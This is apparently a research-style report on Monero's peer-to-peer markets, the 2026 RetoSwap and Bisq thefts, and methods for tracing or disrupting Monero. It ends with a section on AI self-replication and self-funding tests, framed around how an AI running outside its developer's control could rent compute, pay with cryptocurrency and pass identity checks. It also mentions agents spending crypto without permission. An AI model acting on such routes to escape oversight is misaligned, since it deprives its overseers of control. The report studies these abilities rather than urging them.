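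*HedgeSwap* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a financial penalty for backing out of a swap. A party whose coins are locked but never redeemed receives a premium from the other. This is fairer than eigenwallet's deposit because the compensation goes to the injured party and doesn't depend on a dealer's goodwill. For large trades, the parties can raise the premium in rounds instead of risking the full sum at once. The calculations took less than half a second in the basic version, although a real swap would still have to wait for the blockchains.

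Developers have also completed a swap between Monero and Bitcoin Cash, a 2017 offshoot of Bitcoin, on both live networks, according to another post in *Monero-BCH Atomic Swaps*. Bitcoin Cash's lower fees make draining attacks less costly for the victim. *Probabilistic Atomic Swaps for Bitcoin and Friends* (2026) generalises atomic swaps to trades that go through only with an agreed probability, using four standard Bitcoin transactions. Its tests covered Bitcoin and Litecoin, but not Monero.

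## Market observation: trading and use outside the large exchanges

Kopyciok, Victor and Schmid surveyed Monero's peer-to-peer markets in 2025. Their main example was the largest network running Haveno, a program that lets people trade Monero directly. The network handled nearly $2 million in trades in February 2025. The researchers also logged 344 trades over about two weeks, 66 of them against bitcoin. If those two weeks were typical, users made about 25 trades a day, worth a little under $3,000 each on average.

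The other 278 trades were against everything else on offer, including ordinary money. Atomic swaps cannot handle payments in ordinary money, because they need a blockchain on both sides and no protocol can check that a bank transfer has arrived. Haveno and an older program, Bisq, therefore hold coins in escrow and have arbitrators who settle disputes. BasicSwap and eigenwallet use atomic swaps and have no arbitrators.

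### Who holds the keys

The Haveno project publishes software but does not run a market. Separate groups run networks with their own arbitrators, and RetoSwap is the largest. For each trade, the software creates a Monero wallet with three keys, held by the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator. Any two keys can move the coins. The seller puts in the Monero for sale, both traders add a deposit, and the buyer pays outside the system. The traders then normally release the coins together. If they disagree, the arbitrator decides and signs with the winner.

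*The state of XMR P2P trading in 2026* (arnoldnakamura, 2026) lists RetoSwap's deposit as 15%. In a sale of 10 XMR, the seller would lock 11.5 XMR and the buyer 1.5 XMR. A new buyer therefore usually needs to have some Monero already to cover the deposit.

Haveno's developers built it from Bisq's code, but Bisq holds bitcoin in escrow rather than Monero. Someone who sells Monero on Bisq sends it directly to the buyer and then receives the escrowed bitcoin. Only the two traders have keys to the escrow. If they disagree, a mediator suggests how to divide the bitcoin. If that fails, a transaction they signed at the start can send the bitcoin to an address belonging to Bisq's DAO, whose token holders vote on its decisions. An arbitrator can then compensate the trader who was in the right.

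BasicSwap comes from the developers of Particl, a small cryptocurrency, and its users see each other's offers through Particl's encrypted messaging network. Eigenwallet customers choose from a list of dealers instead. Haveno and Bisq users find each other through seed nodes, which are computers that connect newcomers to the rest of the network. Both programs come with the addresses of their seed nodes.

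| System | Who can move coins in escrow | Who settles disputes | Fees | What could stop trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haveno (RetoSwap) | Any two of buyer, seller and arbitrator | The network's arbitrators | 0.8% or 2% for whoever accepts an offer, as of May 2026 | Loss of arbitrators or seed nodes, or a halt by the operators |
| Bisq | Buyer and seller together | Mediators, then arbitrators | A trading fee in bitcoin or Bisq's own token | Loss of seed nodes, or a halt by the operators |
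| BasicSwap | The swap protocol decides | Nobody | Blockchain fees only | Failure of the messaging network, or too few traders |
| eigenwallet | The swap protocol decides | Nobody | The dealer's margin, usually 0.5% to 4% | Dealers leaving, or loss of the servers that list them |

RetoSwap depends on its arbitrators even when there is no dispute. The security firm Halborn explains that an arbitrator's software automatically carries out several tasks while a trade is being set up. If all the arbitrators went offline, new trades would stop, but traders who had already locked their coins could still finish because together they hold two of the three keys.

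The arbitrators' legal position is also uncertain. An arbitrator who holds one of the three keys cannot move anyone's Monero alone but can with one trader's help. The recital to the EU's ban doesn't settle whether that counts as control.

The swap programs avoid this problem but need people to maintain them. In *UnstoppableSwap is now Eigenwallet*, binarybaron recalls working on the project alone when it was the only working implementation of Bitcoin–Monero swaps. If the developers left, existing copies would keep working until a change to either coin's network broke them, as the planned replacement of Monero's ring signatures would.

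### Volumes in 2026

RetoSwap has not grown much since Kopyciok and colleagues measured it. In March 2026 arnoldnakamura, who trades on these markets, put its volume at about $2 million a month. *Haveno Brought Back the Arbitrator Multisig and Attackers Just Hijacked It* (2026), a blog post, gives the same figure for May, citing the directory KYCnot.me.

 The two estimates may share an origin, so they are weaker confirmation of each other than they appear.

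A steady volume in dollars also means that fewer coins changed hands, because Monero's price rose. A coin cost about $230 before the jump of April 2025 and about $386 in May 2026, so $2 million buys roughly 8,700 XMR at the earlier price and 5,200 XMR at the later one. The delistings of 2024 and 2025 therefore don't seem to have sent a growing number of traders to RetoSwap, though a rounded estimate could hide a moderate rise.

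RetoSwap is much smaller than a large exchange. KuCoin's main Monero market traded about $62.6 million on the day KuCoin announced its exit, equal to RetoSwap's monthly volume about every 46 minutes. That day was unusually busy, and exchange volumes can include traders dealing with themselves to make a market look active. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, KuCoin would match RetoSwap's monthly volume in about eight hours.

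RetoSwap also competes for users with other Haveno networks. One of them, DawnSwap, requires a deposit of only 5% but charges about 2% in fees, according to arnoldnakamura, and has less liquidity. Offers on one network are not available on the other, so a seller has to choose one or split their coins between the two.

Atomic swaps may add a similar amount of trading. eigenwallet estimates that its software has handled more than 80 million euros' worth of swaps over a lifetime of more than three years. Spread over four years, that would be about 1.7 million euros a month. Outsiders would struggle to check the project's estimate because successful swaps leave no public trade log. The project advertises swaps of 20 to 500,000 euros, but the largest swaps are possible only if a dealer has that much Monero to sell.

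### The closure of LocalMonero

Before RetoSwap, many people traded on LocalMonero, a website where users posted offers and staff settled disputes. *Haveno vs XMRBazaar vs OpenMonero* (arnoldnakamura, 2026) reports that LocalMonero shut down in May 2024 and its sister site AgoraDesk followed that November. The operators cited a mix of internal and external factors without giving details, so it is uncertain how much regulation contributed.

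LocalMonero's users traded with each other, but they relied on one business to run the website. When the operators quit in May 2024, the market closed, regardless of how many people still wanted to trade. RetoSwap launched the same month, on 14 May. If its operators left, users could keep the software, and another group could set up new arbitrators and seed nodes. But users had to trust a complicated new program with their money.

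### The thefts of May and June 2026

Bisq was the first of the two escrow systems to lose users' money in 2026. On 1 May an attacker stole 11.59 bitcoin from ten people, three of whom bore most of the loss, according to Bisq's *Security Incident Post-Mortem*. The stolen coins would be worth about $710,000 at the late November 2026 price of roughly $61,500 per bitcoin.

The attacker exploited the Bisq program's failure to reject negative blockchain fees. The trader who accepts an offer proposes the fee, and a negative one made the other trader's program miscalculate how much bitcoin belonged in escrow. The flaw affected only trades between cryptocurrencies. Bisq says its system of vouching for established payment accounts protected trades in ordinary money.

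Bisq halted trading on its platform by requiring users to run a software version that did not exist. The repaired version, 1.10.0, limits each trade to 0.125 bitcoin (about $7,700) and no longer confirms Monero payments automatically. The project proposed repaying the victims in full, subject to approval by its DAO.

One Bisq contributor used AI to find the flaw, much faster than the rest of the team. Bisq thinks the attacker may have found it with similar help. Nobody has confirmed this, but tools that make flaws easier to find are a particular problem for projects like these, which have few developers and publish all their code. AI can also help defenders, and Bisq used it to improve how it builds its software.

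RetoSwap suffered a larger theft on 20 May. The attacker joined trades as an ordinary user, which gave them one of the three keys to each escrow wallet. They then sent the other trader's program a message forged to look like the arbitrator's. The program accepted it without checking the sender and treated the attacker as the arbitrator, which gave them a second key. Two keys were enough to take the victim's coins once they arrived in the wallet.

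BlockSec, another security firm, put the loss at 7,000 XMR, or about $2.7 million, and also traced it to the forged message. This loss exceeds RetoSwap's estimated monthly trading volume. An attacker can take that much because offers build up, and one person can accept many large ones at once. Most of the losses came from large trades between cryptocurrencies, according to MEXC's *RetoSwap Suspends Trading Following Second Exploit in Haveno Protocol* (2026).

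Bisq removed arbitrators' keys from its escrow in 2019 because, as *Haveno Brought Back the Arbitrator Multisig and Attackers Just Hijacked It* recounts, it feared a hacked arbitrator could "sweep the offer book and steal all locked funds". Haveno brought the arbitrator's key back for a practical reason. Bisq's replacement depends on time-locked Bitcoin transactions, and Monero lacks the scripts to copy them.

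Bisq remained vulnerable to theft after it removed the third key. In April 2020, a thief exploited a different flaw in the trade protocol to take 3 bitcoin and 4,000 XMR from seven Bisq traders. The May 2026 theft did not involve an arbitrator's key either. In both 2026 cases, the attackers got in through messages that the programs should have checked, without breaking the underlying cryptography.

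MEXC reported that RetoSwap's operators responded by banning the attacker's address and raising the minimum program version to 2.0.0, which halted trading. This probably prevented further losses. It also shows that a few people can stop a market that its users regard as decentralised, and a court or an attacker with control over those people could make them do it. Users could remove the version check from their own copies of the program, but each would then need a trading partner who had done the same.

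A repaired version, 1.6.0, came out a few days later and always checks a trader's or arbitrator's identity against known cryptographic keys. RetoSwap, which had once abolished its trading fees, also raised them to help the victims. According to NewReleases' *github retoaccess1/haveno-reto 1.6.0-reto*, the person accepting an offer would pay 0.8% in trades between cryptocurrencies and 2% in trades against ordinary money.

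These fees would take years to cover the loss. If RetoSwap handled $2 million a month and every trade paid 2%, it would collect $40,000 a month and need more than five and a half years to raise $2.7 million. At 0.8%, it would need about 14 years. Fees from people who post offers would shorten this somewhat, and losing customers would lengthen it.

Trading had resumed by 16 June, when another attacker accepted offers as a buyer, forced the trades into arbitration and obtained Monero without sending the bitcoin. RetoSwap halted trading again and said it would reopen only after testing and releasing a patch. By 21 June it had released version 1.7.0, for which NewReleases lists several new checks on arbitrators' messages and dispute payouts. The release removed the stated obstacle to reopening, but it does not confirm that trading restarted.

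THORChain lets users swap coins against pools that other people have funded. The Block's *THORChain resumes trading five weeks after $10.7 million exploit* (2026) reported that THORChain's developers were already testing Monero swaps. If those go live, people could trade Monero without finding a particular buyer or seller, but they would depend on a system that had just spent five weeks offline after a $10.7 million theft.

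### What transaction counts can show

People have continued to send Monero despite the delistings. TRM Labs' *Monero in 2025*, published in February 2026, found that the network handled significantly more transactions in 2024 and 2025 than in 2020 and early 2021. The firm concludes that demand comes mainly from people who want privacy enough to accept extra trouble for it, rather than from casual traders.

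The transaction count is good evidence that the delistings did not end Monero's use. It is much weaker evidence about who the users are, partly because most exchange trading never reaches the ledger. If a customer buys 5 XMR on KuCoin and later sells it there, KuCoin changes two entries in its own database and the Monero network records nothing, so casual trading could collapse without much effect on the count.

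Moving a trade away from an exchange can raise the number of Monero transactions. A completed Haveno trade needs at least three, one from each trader to fund the escrow and one to pay it out. This effect is too small to explain TRM's trend, because 344 trades would add only about a thousand transactions in two weeks, while the network handles tens of thousands a day. But people who move their savings off a closing exchange also add transactions without buying anything.

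The transaction count also doesn't measure how much money people send. Monero hides amounts, and payments of $5 and $5 million each count as one transaction. The number of users is just as hard to estimate, because one person can make a hundred transactions in a day, while an exchange or mining pool can pay fifteen people in one. Stealth addresses also prevent analysts from grouping payments by recipient, which is often possible with Bitcoin.

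The purpose of a transaction is also hidden, so a donation, a drug purchase and a transfer between one person's own wallets look alike. Some transactions may serve only to burden the network, which is one explanation for the record number in March 2024. That surge occurred in one of the two years that TRM describes as high.

Monero activity in 2024 and 2025 could exceed its 2020 level and still be lower than it would have been without the delistings. TRM does not estimate what activity would have been without them, so its finding does not rule out that the delistings slowed Monero's growth.

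### Darknet markets: TRM and Chainalysis

TRM Labs has more direct evidence of Monero's use on darknet markets, hidden websites that mostly sell drugs and other illegal goods. Of the markets that opened in 2025, 48% accepted only Monero, a sharp increase on earlier years. TRM found the shift especially strong in markets serving Western customers and attributes it to better tracing of bitcoin and stablecoins.

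A year earlier, in March 2025, TRM's competitor Chainalysis had described the opposite movement, arguing that delistings were sending darknet markets back to Bitcoin because a seller who cannot easily cash out Monero has a reason to prefer a coin that every exchange accepts. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) found that bitcoin still dominated darknet sales, even though stablecoins had become more common in crypto crime generally.

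Much of this disagreement arises because TRM counted new markets, whereas Chainalysis described sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 markets open in a year and 12 of them (48%) accept only Monero. If each new market sells $1 million worth of goods and the established markets sell $500 million worth for bitcoin, the Monero-only markets account for about 2% of all sales.

The two firms also looked at different periods. The report from early 2025 mostly reflects 2024, when Binance and Kraken's European business dropped Monero. TRM's figure covers markets that opened in 2025. Some operators may have returned to bitcoin after the delistings, while later ones may have decided that its traceability was the greater danger.

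Chainalysis's sales figures also tend to overstate bitcoin's share relative to Monero's, because analysts can add up bitcoin payments to a market once they know its addresses but cannot do the same for Monero. TRM can learn which coins a market accepts from the market's website, without tracing payments.

Chainalysis and TRM both sell tracing services. Chainalysis benefits if customers believe that most crypto crime remains on ledgers it can read. TRM advertises help with Monero investigations, so it benefits if customers see Monero as a growing problem that still leaves clues. Neither company gives enough detail in these reports for an outsider to reproduce its counts.

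Bitcoin could therefore have kept most darknet sales while new markets increasingly chose Monero. The two firms do disagree about the direction of change, and on that question TRM's evidence is stronger for 2025 because it is newer and does not depend on seeing Monero payments. The 48% is not Monero's share of the drug trade, nor does it show that most Monero users are criminals.

Supporters of Monero acknowledge that criminals use it. Douglas Tuman, founder of the Monero marketplace XMRBazaar, said they choose it because it works like "true untraceable digital cash", ForkLog reported. In the same article, the developer Luke Parker said the project aims to protect people's right to privacy from banks and governments.

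### Why most ransoms are still in bitcoin

Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them unless paid, have good reason to want Monero because bitcoin payments can be traced. After Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid a gang 75 bitcoin in May 2021, US authorities traced the money and recovered 63.7 bitcoin within a month. To avoid this risk, some gangs offer victims a discount for paying in Monero, but TRM Labs finds that victims still pay the overwhelming majority of ransoms in bitcoin. Chainalysis agrees that bitcoin dominates.

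Both firms see bitcoin payments more easily than Monero payments, so they may undercount Monero. The bias is probably smaller here than for darknet sales, because victims, insurers and professional negotiators know which coin they used and often report it.

A large part of the explanation is that victims have difficulty buying Monero. A company that has to pay $2 million within a few days can buy bitcoin from many large brokers. The same sum in Monero would equal a month of trading on RetoSwap, or about 260 trades on Bisq, which limits each trade to about $7,700. The sum also exceeds the $1.8 million of market depth that Monero had after Binance's announcement in 2024, so a quick purchase could have moved the price noticeably.

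Victims probably turn down the discount because they struggle to find enough Monero before the deadline and to satisfy lawyers. Paying a gang that is under sanctions can be illegal, and a bitcoin address at least gives the victim something to check against a sanctions list. Cost alone does not explain the refusals. If a gang asks for $1 million in bitcoin or $900,000 in Monero, a victim who could buy all the Monero at 4% above the market price would pay an extra $36,000 and still save $64,000.

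The gang faces the same shortage of buyers when it wants to spend the money. But it can accept bitcoin and convert some of it to Monero later, in smaller amounts and when it chooses. The suspected thief of April 2025 converted enough bitcoin to drive up Monero's price. Looking only at which coin victims pay in therefore understates how much criminals use Monero, because it misses these later conversions.

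## Technical studies: how far Monero can be traced or disrupted

A gang may convert a bitcoin ransom into Monero to hide where the money goes. Investigators who have only Monero's ledger usually lose the trail, although this was not true in the coin's early years. But investigators often have other evidence. Möser and colleagues considered an investigator who also had an exchange's record of withdrawals and a merchant's record of deposits. To show that a customer of the exchange paid the merchant, this investigator only needs to link a coin the customer withdrew to a deposit the merchant received. Internet addresses, trade data and other coins' ledgers can also help.

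### Decoy elimination in early transactions

Monero originally let people spend coins without any decoys, which made transactions smaller and cheaper. By April 2017, 64% of all inputs on the ledger (an input is one coin being spent) had no decoys. Payments made this way were as easy to trace as bitcoin payments, and they also exposed payments made by other people.

Suppose Alice spends coin A with coin B as her only decoy, and Bob spends coin B with no decoys. Anyone can see that Bob spent B, so Alice must have spent A. If Carol's payment lists A and C, she must have spent C, and each deduction can lead to another. Alice could not have protected herself by checking whether B was already spent, because Bob might spend it months after her payment. Monero's software made the problem worse by picking decoys that were already visibly spent.

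Möser and colleagues repeated this elimination across the whole ledger and identified the real coin in 63% of the inputs that had at least one decoy. Using many decoys made tracing less likely, but the team could still trace about 24% of inputs with ten or more.

They also found a way to guess the rest. The newest coin in a ring was usually the real one, because people tend to spend coins soon after receiving them, whereas the software picked many old coins as decoys. This held for 92% of the inputs they had already traced. Traceable inputs tended to have older decoys, which made the guess look more accurate than it was, so they estimated 80% accuracy for all inputs with decoys. In a test with their own payments, the guess was right about 95% of the time when they waited an average of half an hour before spending a coin. With an average wait of a day, it was right only 42% of the time, though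 that test had just 12 payments.

Monero's developers closed the first weakness in stages. From March 2016 the network required at least two decoys, and the share of inputs that elimination could trace fell from 95% that month to 20% in January 2017. Monero introduced confidential amounts that January. Coins with hidden amounts could only serve as decoys for each other, and none could be spent without decoys, so elimination had no known spends to start from. In September 2017 the minimum rose to four decoys, and the software began choosing more recent ones so that guessing the newest coin was the real one would work less often.

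The percentages from 2017 are therefore a poor guide to payments made today with fifteen decoys. But the old payments are still on the ledger, and their senders cannot add decoys now. Möser and colleagues estimated that the weaknesses might affect more than 200,000 transactions from July 2016 to February 2017 alone. Payments made today could also become traceable if someone discovers a new flaw later.

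### Linking Haveno trades to Bitcoin payments

A newer study by Kopyciok and colleagues exploited the way people trade Monero rather than the signatures. Haveno's escrow leaves a recognisable pattern on the ledger. Both traders send coins to the escrow, usually in the same block, and within 24 hours a payout spends one coin from each deposit. Ring signatures hide which of sixteen coins each of the payout's two inputs spends. However, if one ring includes a coin from one of two neighbouring deposits, the other ring is unlikely to include a coin from the partner deposit by chance. Haveno transactions also carried higher fees than most Monero transactions, which ruled out many other candidates.

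The Monero network processed 371,206 transactions over 14 days in early 2025. Of these, 14,666 were structured like a payout, and 671 of those also had a matching pair of deposits. The researchers logged only 344 trades on RetoSwap in almost the same period. Unless the log missed many trades, nearly half of the 671 matches were coincidences.

The researchers sorted them using Haveno's trade statistics. The program blurs the published time of each trade by up to a day, but it announced each trade to the network as soon as the trade finished, so anyone listening could record the real time. The researchers compared those times with the patterns and found 98 possible matches for 65 of the 66 trades against bitcoin.

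They then looked for the bitcoin payments. Haveno blurs the published amount by up to 5% but gave the true exchange rate, and it accepts Monero amounts with no more than four decimal places. If the rate is 0.0022 BTC per XMR and the published amount is about 10 XMR, a payment of 0.022 BTC is a good candidate because it comes to exactly 10 XMR. A payment of 0.0217019 BTC comes to 9.8645 XMR, which Haveno allows but few people would choose.

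Even with these limits, an average of 933 Bitcoin transactions fitted each pattern. The researchers got short lists only by assuming that people trade round amounts, such as multiples of 0.1 or 0.25 XMR. This left candidates for 50 trades, with a median of one candidate per trade and an average of 2.5.

A single candidate may still be the wrong one. If the real trade was for 9.8645 XMR, the filter would discard the real payment and might keep a stranger's. The researchers could check their results only for five trades they had made themselves. They found the Monero transactions for all five, and their lists of bitcoin candidates included the real payment each time. Five trades show that the method can work but are too few to show how often, since a method that succeeded only 55% of the time would still get all five right about one time in twenty.

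A correct match can be enough to identify a buyer who got the bitcoin from an exchange that checks identities. The method does not show where the Monero goes after the payout. It also can't match trades between Monero and ordinary money, because the ordinary-money payment isn't recorded on a public ledger, although the bank can see it.

Kopyciok and colleagues suggested that Haveno use the same fees as other Monero software and publish its statistics only as daily totals. It is unclear whether Haveno has made either change. A fix would protect only later trades, because anyone who logged the earlier announcements can still compare them with the two ledgers.

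### What the network's nodes can see

Before a payment reaches the ledger, it passes between computers called nodes, which can see each other's internet (IP) addresses. Monero uses a system called Dandelion++ to hide where a payment started. The sender's node passes the payment to one of two chosen neighbours, which may pass it to one of its own, and so on until a node broadcasts it to everyone. A spy who receives the payment before the broadcast can guess that it started at the node that sent it to them, but the guess is often wrong because that node may only have been passing it on.

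Kopyciok and Victor (2025), in *Friend or Foe?*, ran ordinary Monero nodes in five cities for two days in June 2025 and recorded the traffic. Of the 13,050 nodes they connected with, 1,877 (14.38%) behaved in ways that the standard software would not. At least 1,582 of these appeared to have a single operator. All of this group had addresses at one hosting network, LionLink, and they completely filled several blocks of addresses. When other nodes requested addresses to connect to, more than 500 nodes in the group sent only the group's own, which would draw more connections to it.

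This study is the source of the 14–15% figure that TRM Labs, where Victor works, published in February 2026. The firm warned that unusual behaviour is not necessarily malicious and did not name an operator. Kopyciok and Victor think one well-resourced actor is the best explanation, but they acknowledge that their data cannot prove that actor's intent.

A later count, in *Peering into Privacy* by Psarras and Trautwein, gave a far higher figure. On 24 February 2026 they contacted every node they could reach and flagged 13,420 of 16,454 (81.6%) as likely spies. They flagged a node if it gave one identity when it first connected and another when they checked it. All the flagged nodes had addresses at one hosting company, Spruce Creek Networks.

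The two percentages do not show a trend, because they come from different methods. The crawl counted each combination of IP address and port as a node, so one machine could appear as thousands of nodes. It also missed nodes that do not accept incoming connections, many of which belong to ordinary users. A sender's privacy depends less on the total number of spy nodes than on how many of them the sender's own node connects to. Monero's software limits that number by preferring connections to nodes in different address ranges.

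In the 2025 study, the suspected single operator had 6.69% of the outgoing connections of a node with default settings, which is roughly the chance that a given payment goes to the operator first. If someone made ten payments, each through a freshly chosen neighbour, the operator would have about a 50% chance of receiving at least one directly. Kopyciok and Victor point out that the operator can be confident about the source if the sender's node accepts no incoming connections, since such a node would not relay other people's payments. They also cite an estimate that an attacker with 20% of the network could intercept about 70% of transactions and narrow each down to 32 possible senders.

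Users can block suspicious nodes with a list that Monero's contributors maintain. In the 2025 study, nodes that used the list and made more connections had 3.18% of their outgoing connections with unusual nodes of any kind, compared with 7.78% under the default settings. The list missed 734 of the 1,877 unusual nodes but blocked the whole LionLink group. By February 2026, it also covered all but one of the nodes that Psarras and Trautwein flagged, although only about 46% of the remaining nodes appeared to use it.

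Users can also send payments through Tor to hide their IP address. According to *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network*, however, a Monero node on Tor passes its own transactions to only two other Tor nodes before they reach the open network. An attacker who controls one of those two nodes therefore knows that any transaction arriving from the user's node is the user's own.

An IP address can lead the police to a household, but it doesn't reveal the amount or recipient of a payment. Messages between nodes leave no public record, so someone has to be watching the network when a payment is sent to find the IP address, whereas decoy elimination works on payments from years ago.

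### The $120 million case of June 2026

Large sums are easiest to follow just before they enter Monero. On 11 June 2026, an address on the Tron blockchain received 120.2 million USDT. The investigator ZachXBT followed the money as it moved on, and The Defiant's *Monero Jumps 30% After ZachXBT Traces $120M USDT Laundering Run* reported the amounts:

| Where the money went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Deposit addresses at KuCoin | More than $17.5 million |
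| Instant swap services | $8 million |
| Bitcoin and Ethereum, through a tool called Near Intents | $8 million |
| An address that Tether, the issuer of USDT, froze on 12 June | $72 million |
| Not itemised | About $14.7 million |

CoinDesk's *Monero prices rocket to $438 amid $120 million onchain laundering maze* (2026) put the KuCoin deposits at more than $12 million, a figure probably from an earlier stage of the trace.

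The table has no row for Monero because outsiders could not measure how much the owner bought. ZachXBT inferred the purchases from the price, which rose from about $330 to $420 as the orders went through. At most about $48 million, and probably less, was converted to Monero, because Tether froze 60% of the $120 million while it was still in USDT. Headlines that described all $120 million going through Monero were wrong.

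KuCoin and the swap services could have seen more than ZachXBT did. They would know which deposits paid for Monero and where they sent it, and KuCoin might have the customer's name. An outsider could not follow the coins after they were sent. ZachXBT also did not establish where the $120 million came from, but Monero was not the reason, because that part of the trail was on public ledgers.

A similar case followed in November, when someone apparently stole more than $106 million in stablecoins from an unnamed EU organisation's exchange accounts, according to 品傳媒's *歐盟實體疑遭盜逾1.06億美元穩定幣* (2026). The thief converted much of it into ether, which no issuer can freeze, and some of it into Monero. ZachXBT published eleven Ethereum addresses linked to the theft. The remaining leads were the balances at such addresses and the transfers through named swap services.

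Both cases show why speed matters to investigators and thieves. Tether could freeze the $72 million because the owner had not yet converted it. Converting that much quickly would have been difficult, since a smaller purchase had raised the price by more than a quarter.

### The planned replacement for ring signatures

The planned FCMP++ upgrade (full-chain membership proofs) would remove decoys. It would hide a coin among almost all of the more than 100 million coins ever created on the ledger, instead of among sixteen.

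The software would arrange these coins as the leaves of a tree. Each branching point would contain a short number computed from everything below it, so the number at the root would depend on every coin. To spend a coin, Alice would prove that she knows a path from one of the leaves to the root and that her key image belongs to the coin on that leaf. The key image would still prevent double spending. The proof would be "zero-knowledge", meaning it lets the network verify these claims without revealing the coin or the path.

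The upgrade would remove the list of decoys, so an analyst could no longer eliminate decoys or guess that the newest coin is the real one. The Haveno pattern would also become much harder to find, because a payout would no longer point to a pair of deposits. The upgrade would not hide IP addresses, bitcoin payments or an exchange's records, or change the rings already on the ledger.

FCMP++ had no launch date when EconoTimes reported on it in October 2026, so at the start of December Monero users still appeared to depend on rings of sixteen.

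That delay matters more if AI can help pick out the real coin, which is disputed. A ring signature gives a model nothing to learn from, since it looks the same whichever coin is real. But the choice of decoys, the timing of payments and the habits of particular wallets might contain patterns that people have missed. For years, the real coin was usually the newest in its ring, so guessing the newest worked well. A model would also need example transactions in which the real coin is known. Investigators could get these from seized wallets or by making their own payments, as Möser and colleagues did, but that study predates today's larger rings and better decoys.

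It would be hard to follow money through several payments, even with a good model, because the chance of a mistake grows with each one. Random guesses from rings of sixteen have a one in 4,096 chance of picking the right coin three times in a row. Möser and colleagues estimated that guessing the newest coin was right 45% of the time with four decoys and the software of early 2017. A model with that accuracy would get all three right about 9% of the time, which could give the police a lead but would be poor evidence in court. If the police already had records from both ends of the chain, they might need to get only one or two steps right.

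### Qubic and the risk of disruption

An opponent who cannot trace Monero could try to make it unreliable. Miners compete to solve puzzles in order to add new blocks of transactions to the ledger, and when two versions of the ledger conflict, the network keeps the one that took more computing work to produce. Someone with more than half of the computing power can therefore always replace recent blocks. They could reverse their own payments or keep other people's off the ledger, but they could not spend anyone else's coins or see the hidden details of transactions.

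In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project that puts its miners' computers to other uses, claimed to have carried out a "51% takeover" of Monero. Lee and Kim (2025) tested the claim in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Monero hides who receives the reward for each block, but Qubic published its view keys after each week of mining, so Lee and Kim could check which rewards were Qubic's. From August to mid-October, Qubic mined an average of 23.38% of blocks. Its share approached or briefly passed 50% in some hours but never reached 51% over a whole day.

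Qubic could still rewrite recent blocks with less than half of the network's mining power, through a strategy called selfish mining. Suppose the public ledger ends at block 100, and the pool finds blocks 101 and 102 but keeps them secret. When another miner publishes a different block 101, the pool releases its two. The network switches to the longer version and discards the other miner's block, along with the work that went into it. The transactions in that block have to wait for a later one.

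The strategy can also backfire, because a pool that keeps a block secret may lose the race and the reward. If *α* is the pool's share of the computing power, and other miners never build on its block when there is a tie, its expected share of the blocks that count is

*R* = (4*α*²(1 − *α*)² − *α*³) / (1 − *α* − 2*α*² + *α*³)

The formula gives more than *α* only if the pool has more than a third of the mining power. During the periods when Qubic seemed to be mining selfishly, its average share of the mining power was 28.33%. The formula gives 24.56% for that share, and Qubic actually got 25.75%. Including the quieter periods in between, Lee and Kim calculated that Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, when honest mining would have earned it about 11,505.

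The missing 460 blocks were worth around $81,000, based on Monero's reward of 0.6 XMR per block and its price of about $293 in mid-October 2025. That was a small cost for the disruption. An attacker would also have to assemble the computing power, but Qubic could attract miners with bonuses and recover much of the cost by selling the Monero they earned.

The damage was limited too. The network discarded more blocks than usual and more often had to replace several in a row. But new blocks kept arriving at close to the normal rate, and Monero's price ended the period only 1% lower, while Qubic's own token lost 43%. Lee and Kim note that Qubic may have valued the publicity more than the mining income.

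For ordinary users, the main effect was a longer wait before they could trust a payment, as in eigenwallet's swaps. A government or rival that kept a real majority of mining power for weeks could do much more harm, including blocking nearly all payments. It would struggle to block only particular people's payments, because Monero prevents miners from seeing who is paying whom.

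## Tests of AI agents and the case of an AI that is cut off

Most people who use Monero's remaining markets also have a bank account. A cut-off AI, which runs outside its developer's control and has no identified account anywhere, would have to rely on those markets or find another way to get computing power. No published evaluation appears to have tested whether an AI can obtain, trade or spend a privacy coin, but researchers have tested several of the abilities this would require, and AI agents have already spent cryptocurrency without permission.

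### Tests of self-replication

The newest tests examine whether AI models can copy themselves to other people's machines, which would cost them nothing. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), from Anthropic, reports tests on cheap internet-connected devices such as off-brand TV boxes. A small model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in a simplified test.

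Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The copies might take days to double in number, but shutting down one data centre would not stop them all.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) deals more directly with payment. It describes software agents that rent servers with bitcoin and start new copies of themselves there. A person launches the first agent, and after that the agents follow economic settings that each copy inherits from its parent. The experiment used replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a server market, so it tested the mechanism but not whether real sellers would keep the agents as customers.

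In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* showed that freely downloadable models could break into simple targets and copy themselves there. The most capable models succeeded much more often on the same targets. An AI looking for somewhere to run can choose the weakest machines it finds and avoid well-defended servers, which would be harder to break into.

The best-known test that involves money is RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

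That 60% covers all eleven evaluations, so it is not the rate at which models passed identity checks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, reports that the models in the original RepliBench study struggled particularly with identity verification. AISI found that models were better at simplified tasks involving money and computing than at copying themselves to a new machine and staying there. The 2026 replication tests suggest that models have since improved at copying themselves. There are no comparable new figures for identity checks, and a score from summer 2025 probably understates what current models can do.

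In 2024, METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of rogue replication, in which AI agents multiply and acquire resources without human control. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. METR still gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and concentrated on general autonomy and the ability to adapt, which an agent would need to replicate anyway.

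### Tests of earning money

An AI that rents its computers also needs an income. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for paying its own way as

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*

where *E*[*R*] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period and *C* is the cost of running it for that period. The cost includes the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

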